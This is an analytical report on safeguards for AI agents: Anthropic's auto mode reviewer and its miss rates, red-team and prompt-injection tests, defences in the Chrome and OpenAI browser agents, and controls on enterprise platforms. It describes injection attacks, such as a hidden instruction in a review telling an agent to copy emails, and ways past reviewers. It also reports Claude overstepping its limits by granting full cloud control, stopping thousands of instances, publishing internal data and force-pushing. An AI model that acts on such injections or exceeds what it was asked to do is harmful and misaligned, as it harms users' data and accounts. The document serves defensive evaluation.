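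Without configuration, the reviewer has to guess which systems are sensitive. For example, it treats a server as sensitive if its name contains "prod". A company that calls its live database "atlas" would need to identify it in the configuration.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The table shows the effect of adding the second stage.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
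|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic could have shipped a more cautious reviewer, but it would have blocked roughly one ordinary action in twelve, and users would probably have turned it off.

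If each ordinary action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session with 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. Some of those denials were probably correct, but false alarms alone could produce a figure of that size.

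The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. OpenAI's 9.7% for Auto-review falls inside this range, so the two figures would not show which reviewer is better even if the tests had been alike.

The interval also does not account for problems with how Anthropic chose and used the cases. The cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set contains no overeager action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

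In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger, such as Claude being about to force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Force-pushing is one way to carry out a request to "Clean up the PR", for example, but the request doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new action too. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is understandable, because people rarely spell out everything they are willing to allow, and a reviewer that required exact wording would block a lot of work they want done.

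The current rules require more explicit consent. According to Anthropic, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to force-push, and the approval normally covers one action. This should reduce misses, but the August results do not include a repeat of the test on real overeager actions, so the effect on the 17% miss rate is unknown.

### Whether people do better

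In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was clearly better for people who skipped permissions entirely, but arguably worse for people who checked every action carefully. Whether it is a good default therefore depends on how many people check carefully.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that few do. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. People evidently do read and push back when the decision seems worth their attention, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command that runs some tests.

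Many users had also weakened the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions off. For these users, auto mode replaces prompts that had mostly stopped working as a check.

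Outside research has also found problems with user approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that the user's review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, because even an alert user may be unable to judge such a request.

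Developers can approve fewer actions without supervising an agent less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites evidence that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of judging each command, which they can still do in auto mode.

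The most direct evidence is an experiment Anthropic ran through a research vendor. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the remaining figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

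| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Even early on, they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue doesn't explain most of their misses.

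The gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of more than a thousand cases. But the testers may not resemble real users. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so an engineer with access to a company's live database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favoured the reviewer, since most of its known misses involve actions that the user had partly authorised. The published results do not include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The study is good evidence that auto mode beats inattentive approval of obvious dangers, but not that it beats a careful engineer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

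Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, limited to accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

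This comparison avoids the artificial setting but is weaker in other ways. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode would look safer than it was. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped when its own employees were using Claude. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machine instances and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, Claude tried to post an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. These cases show that the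 reviewer can prevent serious mistakes, but Anthropic does not report them alongside the ones the reviewer missed.

### Attacks, and how much the model matters

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the reviewer, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

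Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, so the unseen ones are a fairer test. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. With a starting miss rate of 12%, that would leave 6% still missed and nearly 2% newly missed, or just under 8% in total. So most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

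A second outside test helps to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and connected both products to the same browser tool. It ran each product with and without its reviewer.

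| Product and model | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column mostly compares the models, although the two products also differed in their standing instructions and tools. Of 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 succeeded. The three Claude models' average of 0.09% would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models without a reviewer resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. At least in this test, the choice of model mattered more against prompt injection than the choice of reviewer.

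The harness made a large difference where the model was weaker. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by 69%, from 137 to 42. The test cannot show how much auto mode adds for Claude, because two successes in 2,160 attempts leave almost nothing to prevent. The result also does not extend to overeager actions, where the reviewer had plenty to catch. The 52 cases from March all came from trained Claude models trying to be helpful.

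Anthropic commissioned the test, published it while promoting auto mode, and came out far ahead of its main competitor. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Attacks that work on one Claude model may transfer better to its successors than to GPT, which would count against Anthropic, but Anthropic may also have trained those successors to resist such attacks. Nobody tuned the attacks on the newer models, though a real attacker could. The Codex results were already out of date when Anthropic published them on August 7, because the test used the version available on July 17 and OpenAI had since released a new Auto-review. The test also excluded the protections that both companies build into their browser extensions.

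With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, and repetitions of one scenario tend to have the same outcome. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%.

Attackers can also look for methods that the test did not include. In July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack that got past both auto mode and Auto-review and ran code on the user's machine. The institute's *Exploit Brief* lists Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts, among the affected models.

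## Browser and personal agents: defending against hostile web pages

Coding agents can do much of their work offline, and a company that uses Codex or Claude Code can set limits that its employees cannot override. Browser agents rarely have either protection. They read pages that strangers wrote, often while signed in to the user's email, shopping and bank accounts, and a home user has no administrator to restrict the agent. The browser's maker has to choose safeguards that suit everyone, and the user has to catch whatever those safeguards miss.

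### Why the browser is harder to defend

Browsers normally enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading the user's data on another, so a malicious page cannot read the inbox open in the next tab. An agent can read both the page and the inbox, because its job often involves carrying information between sites. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes each site as a separate trust zone and each of the agent's tools as a way for data to move between zones.

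*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, demonstrated cross-site data theft in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The researchers found the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, though an attacker would first need a successful prompt injection.

Email is an easy way to attack an agent, since anyone who knows the user's address can send it text to read. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made public in 2025, that let a crafted email extract confidential data without the user clicking or approving anything. Version control can usually restore a file that a coding agent damages, but there is no similar way to recall a payment or a leaked bank statement.

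Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. According to SuperAlign's summary of the system card, none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model worked as a coding agent in a constrained environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would, about 18% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was nearly 80% without those safeguards and above 50% with them. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries, so the model apparently resisted some attacks however often the attacker repeated them. The attacks may have differed between the two settings, which would explain part of the gap. Newer Claude models resisted nearly every attack in the Trajectory Labs comparison,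 which used a browser tool.

### How Chrome checks its agent

Google develops both the model, Gemini, and the platform, Chrome. Its browser agent, auto browse, launched in January 2026. It uses a model in the cloud to scroll, click and type in the user's own browser (9to5Google, 2026). Google had set out the security design a month earlier in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August for business customers, describes the same core design.

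Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a review on the shop's page contains hidden instructions to copy the user's recent emails into a form on another site.

Training is the first protection. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses prompting techniques that steer it towards the user's instructions and away from those on the page. Parker still calls the model "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection, because it has to read the page to complete its task. A separate classifier scans the page at the same time and blocks actions based on content it identifies as an attack. The classifier might detect the review, but Parker acknowledges that it cannot flag everything.

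If both fail, the agent proposes to open the inbox. A second model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so the product review cannot influence it directly. Reading email has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, so the critic should veto the action and prompt the agent to plan again. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.

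Anthropic hides tool results from Claude Code's reviewer for the same reason, and both companies' checks have less context as a result. The critic is probably weakest against attacks that stay within the task. If the product review only persuades the agent that a $60 shirt is the best buy, adding it to the cart looks like what the user wanted.

Chrome also limits which origins (roughly, websites) the agent can use. In the full design, Chrome keeps one list per session of origins the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function that has no access to untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. The shop would be on the second list and the inbox on neither, so Chrome would withhold the emails even if the agent requested them. It would also hide an advertisement that the shop's page loads from an unrelated site. Because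 a web address can carry private data, a fixed rule lets the agent use an address written by the model only if that address is known and public.

Google started with only part of the design. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act, and that Google would adjust the limits after seeing how they affected users' tasks. Berschadski describes limiting the agent to relevant origins but does not say whether Chrome now keeps a separate read-only list.

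Even with both lists, the limits offer little protection when the hostile text and the valuable data are on the same site. An agent that answers email must be able to read and write in the inbox, which also contains the attacker's message.

The user is the last layer of defense. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which it identifies from a fixed list. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the password manager does not reveal to the model. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, whether the agent stops to involve the user depends partly on a model's judgment. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

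Google describes this layer more confidently to companies than to consumers. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. But Google's consumer help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists "Completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes the agent might make. The help page is the better guide for users, because a check that depends on a model recognising a purchase will sometimes miss one.

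### What the browser makers have published

Google tests these defences with automated systems that build malicious sites and try to derail the agent. The tests concentrate on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, or do lasting harm, such as stealing passwords. Google uses the attacks' success rate to judge each change to the software, but neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a figure, so the public can examine Chrome's design closely without knowing how often it fails. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

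Anthropic has published attack success rates for its own browser extension, Claude for Chrome. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, reported that in August 2025, 23.6% of attacks succeeded in a test of 123 cases without mitigations. Anthropic then reduced the rate to 11.2%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and barred the extension from financial, adult and cryptocurrency sites. The Alliance regards these protections as soft boundaries, which the model follows but could cross. Although the figures are more than a year old and predate several generations of Claude, customers can see from them that the safeguards stopped only about half of the attacks that had succeeded without them.

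Perplexity, an AI search company, had published little about the safeguards in its Comet browser by the end of 2025, the period that the AI Agent Index covers. Comet may have had undisclosed protections, but customers could not check whether it had anything like Chrome's critic or site limits to keep a hostile page from reaching a signed-in account. The Washington researchers reported their findings to Perplexity and the other companies whose browsers they tested. The missing documentation matters because, as their study shows, a user's safety after a successful injection depends on how the browser separates sites, which users can't see for themselves.

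### OpenAI's agents, from Watch Mode to Dots

OpenAI's early browser agents relied heavily on the user's attention. OpenAI's 2025 system card for a version of Operator, an agent that worked in a remote browser, lists several defences against prompt injection. OpenAI trained the model to resist attacks and added a monitor that paused the agent if it detected anything suspicious on the current screen. The user had to confirm final actions and, under "Watch Mode", supervise the agent on high-risk sites such as email. To limit mistakes, Operator also refused the highest-risk tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a successor that built on these controls and could also run code and connect to the user's other apps.

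When OpenAI launched Atlas that October, it mostly referred readers to the July card for details of its defences against prompt injection. Willison complained about this in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), though he welcomed the detail that OpenAI's security chief then supplied. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) later explained the user controls. Users could run the agent logged out, so it had no accounts to misuse. On sensitive sites, Watch Mode paused the agent if the user switched to another tab.

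OpenAI has used automated attackers to find weaknesses in Atlas. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, when a new type of attack succeeds, OpenAI retrains the model and updates the monitoring and other defences around it.

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, are much harder to supervise because they keep working between conversations, in a browser on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on December 2 that they were available to $20-a-month Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

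The approval protects the last step, but by then the dot has already read outside pages for a task the user never set. This conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 advice to give agents specific instructions because broad ones make it easier for hidden text to mislead them. It may also make the agent's actions harder to check. Chrome's critic can check whether an action helps buy a T-shirt, but a dot that looks for ways to help has a much vaguer goal.

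CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says this model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests in agent settings, such as requests for help planning violence or committing fraud. Such refusals mainly protect other people from the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists protections for users, including a separate check before a dot acts and "Custom Rules" for setting preferences about its actions. A home user who sets these rules does part of the work an administrator would do in a company.

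The table compares the controls that Chrome and dots users encounter. The details for dots come mainly from OpenAI's help pages, as reported in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

| Control | Chrome auto browse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The user's computer | OpenAI's computers |
| Visiting a new site | Chrome checks relevance to the task; the user confirms sensitive sites | The dot asks first if the user chooses "Always ask" |
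| Signing in | The user permits it; the model does not receive the saved password | The user approves it; the model does not see a password from 1Password |
| Buying or booking | Gemini may ask the user to complete a payment and aims to ask before scheduling an event | OpenAI designed dots to ask first |
| Steps left to the user | Finalising financial transactions, accepting terms, creating accounts | The most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password |
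| Following the work | A live log in the browser tab | An Activity view of current and past tasks |

One approval can last a long time in both products. After a user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the site's session expires. Chrome keeps a list of sites where Gemini may sign in automatically, and each site stays on the list until the user removes it. A user who approves a shop login to check one delivery may therefore leave the account open to the agent during later tasks.

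Memory creates a similar problem. The Washington researchers found that some agentic browsers met the preconditions for an attack that plants false information in a chatbot's memory. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's warning that users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories. If an attacker planted false information there, the user would have trouble finding it.

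OpenAI's published figures for prompt injection describe its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct attacks, which are typed into the chat, but a higher one against indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks got through. GPT-6 Luna, whose safety report OpenAI released at the same time, let through 4.2%. The figures for indirect attacks come from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card.

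These rates don't measure the chance that an attack on a dot would succeed, because dots launched on a different model and their other checks should stop some attacks that get past the model. But an attacker who finds one attack that works can send it to many people. Cross also reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made agents copy the attack into their own emails and files.

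### What the companies expect users to do

Neither Google nor OpenAI claims it can eliminate prompt injection. Google describes it as an open challenge and aims to make attacks difficult and costly. In 2025, OpenAI called resistance to it "a hard, open problem" and compared the attacks to online scams, which nobody expects to end. OpenAI now tells users of dots that its defences reduce the risk but do not remove it.

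OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why better filters are unlikely to be enough. Early attacks were blunt commands that a filter might recognise, but the most effective ones now resemble the tricks people use on each other. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that looked like a routine message about company restructuring and worked in 50% of tests with a particular user request. To detect such a message, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the necessary facts.

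OpenAI therefore tries to limit what a successful attack can do. A mechanism called Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker whom some customers will inevitably deceive, and whose employer caps the refunds the worker can give. The comparison suits businesses, but home users have no employer to set limits, so they depend on those OpenAI has built in and any they think to add themselves.

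Training still matters in this approach. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak information fail because the model refuses. It also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person, although using one may not always be practical or affordable. If so, prompt injections may eventually become rare enough for people to accept the remaining risk, as they do with human assistants. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection widely. They would have more reason to use it if agents that can spend money became more common.

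Until then, the companies leave much of the remaining work to users. Google tells users that their own monitoring is the most important protection and that its safeguards are not meant to replace it. It also says they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. But Google lets subscribers to its most expensive plan request up to 200 tasks a day and run several at once, which is more than anyone could watch closely.

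Confirmation requests are more realistic, because they need the user's attention only at certain moments. "Pay $38 to this shop?" is also easier to judge than a line of code. But Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and a leak of private information can be harder to spot than a bad payment. For example, Chrome aims to ask before submitting a web form, but the user would have to notice that one field contains something private.

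Users can protect themselves more reliably by giving the agent less access. They can keep it logged out for research, make it ask before visiting new sites and sign it out when a task is finished. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving banking sites for later. These steps again apply least privilege, but they depend on ordinary people knowing which settings matter and accepting a less useful assistant.

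Businesses can pay for additional protection through Chrome Enterprise Premium. According to Berschadski, it can block an agent from transferring sensitive data and from opening or exporting anything the employee is not allowed to. A home user can stop a task, turn off auto browse or remove its permission to sign in to particular sites, but has no equivalent way to set rules for the data it handles.

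## Enterprise agent platforms: controls the customer must configure

Companies, unlike home users, usually have an administrator who can set rules for everyone's agents, and enterprise agent platforms depend heavily on that person. These platforms let employees build agents from templates or by connecting steps on a screen. The agents update sales records, answer questions from staff or process invoices. The platform provider supplies the controls, but many are off until the customer turns them on.

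Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. In it, 62% of respondents said their organisations were experimenting with AI agents or already using them. The figure indicates how many companies are interested in agents but doesn't cover how they configure them.

### What platform providers disclose

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields of information about each of 30 products, using public sources up to December 31, 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that could act with little supervision, needed no programming skill to set up, and either attracted wide public interest or came from a major developer. Of the 30 products, 13 are enterprise platforms, 12 are chat products (including Claude Code) and five are browser agents.

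Enterprise platforms disclosed the least about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the platforms' safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The table lists the findings most relevant to who supplies which safeguard.

| Finding | Products |
|---|---|
| No documented guardrails | 9 of 30 |
| Guardrail options, but no documented sandbox or other containment | 7 of the 13 enterprise platforms |
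| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 of 30 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Acts autonomously, with no documented way to stop it | 4 of 30 |

The four products with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. A customer whose platform vendor uses another company's model may find a system card only for the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that relying on that card may give buyers false assurance.

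Consumer products tend to have guardrails built in. Platforms for building agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer them as optional modules, and their vendors publish little about any built-in protection. OpenAI therefore makes many safety choices for ChatGPT users but leaves more of them to companies using AgentKit. Leaving a refund limit to the customer makes sense, but a filter against prompt injection depends little on the customer's business.

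Enterprise agents can also be hard to supervise. On six of the platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works without human involvement. For many enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Some platforms offer no way to stop a single run, so the customer has to stop every agent or withdraw the misbehaving one.

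The Index records what companies disclose, without testing how well their agents work. Only four of the 30 companies gave substantive comments when invited to correct their entries. A product with no documented guardrails may therefore have some, and providers may have added more since 2025. Even so, customers can't account for protections they don't know about when deciding which controls to configure.

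### HubSpot Breeze: two halves of one agent

HubSpot sells software for managing sales and customer relationships. To build an agent on its Breeze platform, an employee fills in a prompt template that HubSpot has written. The platform selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI models. The agent therefore combines OpenAI's training, HubSpot's template and tools, and the customer's instructions and permissions.

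HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the employee building an agent can change this, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. The tools mostly reach the customer's own databases, which limits the harm an agent can do to outsiders. HubSpot adds a layer of protection around the model and has had the security firm PacketLabs try to break in, but it publishes neither the methods nor the results. Breeze is one of the four products with no documented way to stop an agent.

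Suppose a customer builds a HubSpot agent that merges duplicate contacts whenever a salesperson adds a new one, and it merges two different people named Maria Lopez. HubSpot could not have known that this customer has many contacts with the same name, or that merging them would mix up two people's contracts. The customer knows both facts but cannot inspect the model to see why it treated the records as duplicates. The customer also does not choose the model, so a change by HubSpot could make the customer's earlier tests out of date.

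Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. They add that this can lead to more robust designs, presumably because neither side can assume the other will prevent an error. HubSpot's published material, however, concentrates on compliance certificates, and the customer becomes responsible for the particular agent's guardrails.

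### What Microsoft Copilot Studio leaves to the customer

Microsoft publishes more detail about its platform, Copilot Studio, which can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The product's *Application Card* describes responsible AI as "a shared commitment between Microsoft and its customers". Microsoft supplies content filters, encryption and checks meant to keep agents within their defined scope. It advises customers to add approval steps for high-impact actions such as payments, automate only reversible tasks where possible, restrict each agent's access, test the agent in an isolated environment and assess their legal obligations.

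The card addresses much of this advice to "end-users", but someone who only chats with a finished agent cannot add an approval step to it. Administrators and "makers", Microsoft's word for the employees who build agents, have to do that. A published copy of the card also contains an unfilled template instruction where Microsoft should explain which weaknesses of Copilot Studio might lead people to trust it too much.

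Microsoft tests the platform with text inputs and checks the responses for nine kinds of problem, including violent content, self-harm and attempts to bypass the safeguards. It also counts tool misuse as a failure. But Microsoft cannot test how an agent will behave with a particular customer's data, tools and instructions, so the customer has to test this.

The table shows the initial settings of the platform's main controls. It draws on Microsoft's overview of security controls and the instructions for each one.

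| Control | Initial setting | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against prompt injection | On | Add an outside check |
| User sign-in | On, but a maker can remove it | Forbid agents without sign-in |
| Connections to data and services | All available to every maker | Block those it has not approved |
| Agents that start automatically | Available to makers | Block the triggers that start them |
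| Tools that use the maker's own login | Allowed | Require each user's login instead |
| Outside check before each tool call | Off | Connect Microsoft Defender or another service |
| Response if that check fails or is late | The action goes ahead | Choose to block it |
| Records of who built or changed an agent | Available to administrators | Review them |

The widest of these defaults applies to connectors, which link an agent to a data source or service. According to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, a company that sets no data policies depends entirely on human reviewers to notice an agent with access it should not have. A data policy can block a connector for everyone who builds agents, much as the managed requirements in Codex stop employees from choosing a weaker sandbox. Since early 2025, Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers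 and no longer allows exempt agents, but this helps only if an administrator has written a policy.

Requiring sign-in is a safer default, but an agent's maker can turn it off. An employee who builds an agent to answer questions about holiday leave might do so to save colleagues time, and anyone with the link could then use the agent. An administrator can prevent this by blocking the connector called "Chat without Microsoft Entra ID authentication in Copilot Studio". A company unaware of this control will leave the decision to each maker.

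An agent that uses its maker's login can also expose data to other users. If a payroll manager connects a salary database with their own login, colleagues who use the agent may be able to see records that their own accounts could not open. itelio, an IT company that reposts Microsoft's notices to customers, reported that from August 25, 2026, administrators would be able to block the use of makers' logins, but that this restriction would be off by default. Microsoft warns that turning it on makes scheduled and autonomous agents fail, because no user is present to supply a login. A company can limit the restriction to selected environments, so it could protect the payroll agent and still let a stock-checking agent run overnight.

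These controls matter more because the people who build agents may have no security training. Microsoft acknowledges in *Enable Defender real-time agent protection during runtime* that platforms like its own let non-technical employees deploy agents without a central security review. Customers cannot turn off agent creation, according to Microsoft's answers to security questions, but an administrator can stop employees from publishing agents.

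### Checking an action before it runs

Access rules cannot stop every harmful action, because an attacker who influences an agent's plan may cause harm using only the permissions the agent already has (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft therefore recommends checking each tool call, and it sells a product, Defender, that does this.

When such a check is connected, Copilot Studio sends the service the user's recent messages, the results of earlier tool calls, the proposed action and the agent's reasons for choosing it. The service returns "allow" or "block". It gets more context than Claude Code's original reviewer did, but also more text that could mislead it. The customer must also decide whether to trust the service with the data, since Microsoft warns that an outside provider may store it in another region.

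Copilot Studio lets an action run by default if the service checking it does not answer within one second. Codex and Claude Code block the action when their reviewers fail. Microsoft's choice keeps agents working during an outage, but a slow check then provides no protection, and a reviewer model that reasons about difficult cases could easily need more than a second. A company whose agents move money should probably choose the setting that blocks the action.

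The security team and the people who run the agent platform must set up Defender together. Microsoft notes that if they leave one connection unfinished, Defender still blocks suspicious actions, but its alerts don't appear in the security team's portal. The team could then miss repeated attacks on the same agent.

For some actions, a company may want a person to decide rather than an automatic control. In a roadmap entry dated September 1, Microsoft (2026) said it planned to release a setting that month to let makers require human approval for a particular tool. Microsoft describes this as a deterministic guardrail because the pause doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions. The person can approve one call, reject it or approve the tool for the whole session. If a support worker approved a refund tool for the session, the agent could presumably issue any number of refunds without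 asking again.

### A refund limit written in code

A company can also write its own rules into the agent's tools as checks in ordinary program code, so the same facts always produce the same result. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails. One of the paper's examples is a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval.

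Suppose a shop adopts that rule, and a customer who has signed in asks for a refund on an $80 coffee maker. The model calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. Before any money moves, the code does the following:

1. It looks up the order and rejects the call if the order belongs to someone else.
2. It adds the requested amount to any earlier or pending refunds on that order, and rejects the call if the total exceeds the price paid.
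3. It pays the refund if the total is $50 or less. Otherwise, it holds the payment until a member of staff approves it.
4. If it rejects the call, it tells the model why, so the model can correct the mistake or explain the refusal to the customer.

The customer's story does not affect the result, because the code never reads it. Adding up the refunds also stops the model from splitting an $80 refund into two payments of $40.

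Code that checks an agent's actions must also use reliable data. In one guardrail that Hong and colleagues tested, an airline agent must supply a user ID before it can cancel a ticket, and the code compares that ID with the ticket owner's. An attacker who persuaded the model to enter the owner's ID would pass the check. The airline can avoid this weakness by taking the user's ID from the login instead of from the model.

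### How many rules code can enforce

To find out how widely this method applies, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety and security. They found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". A developer would have to define "unsafe" before turning that sentence into code. A company that wants enforceable limits must likewise state exactly what its agents may do.

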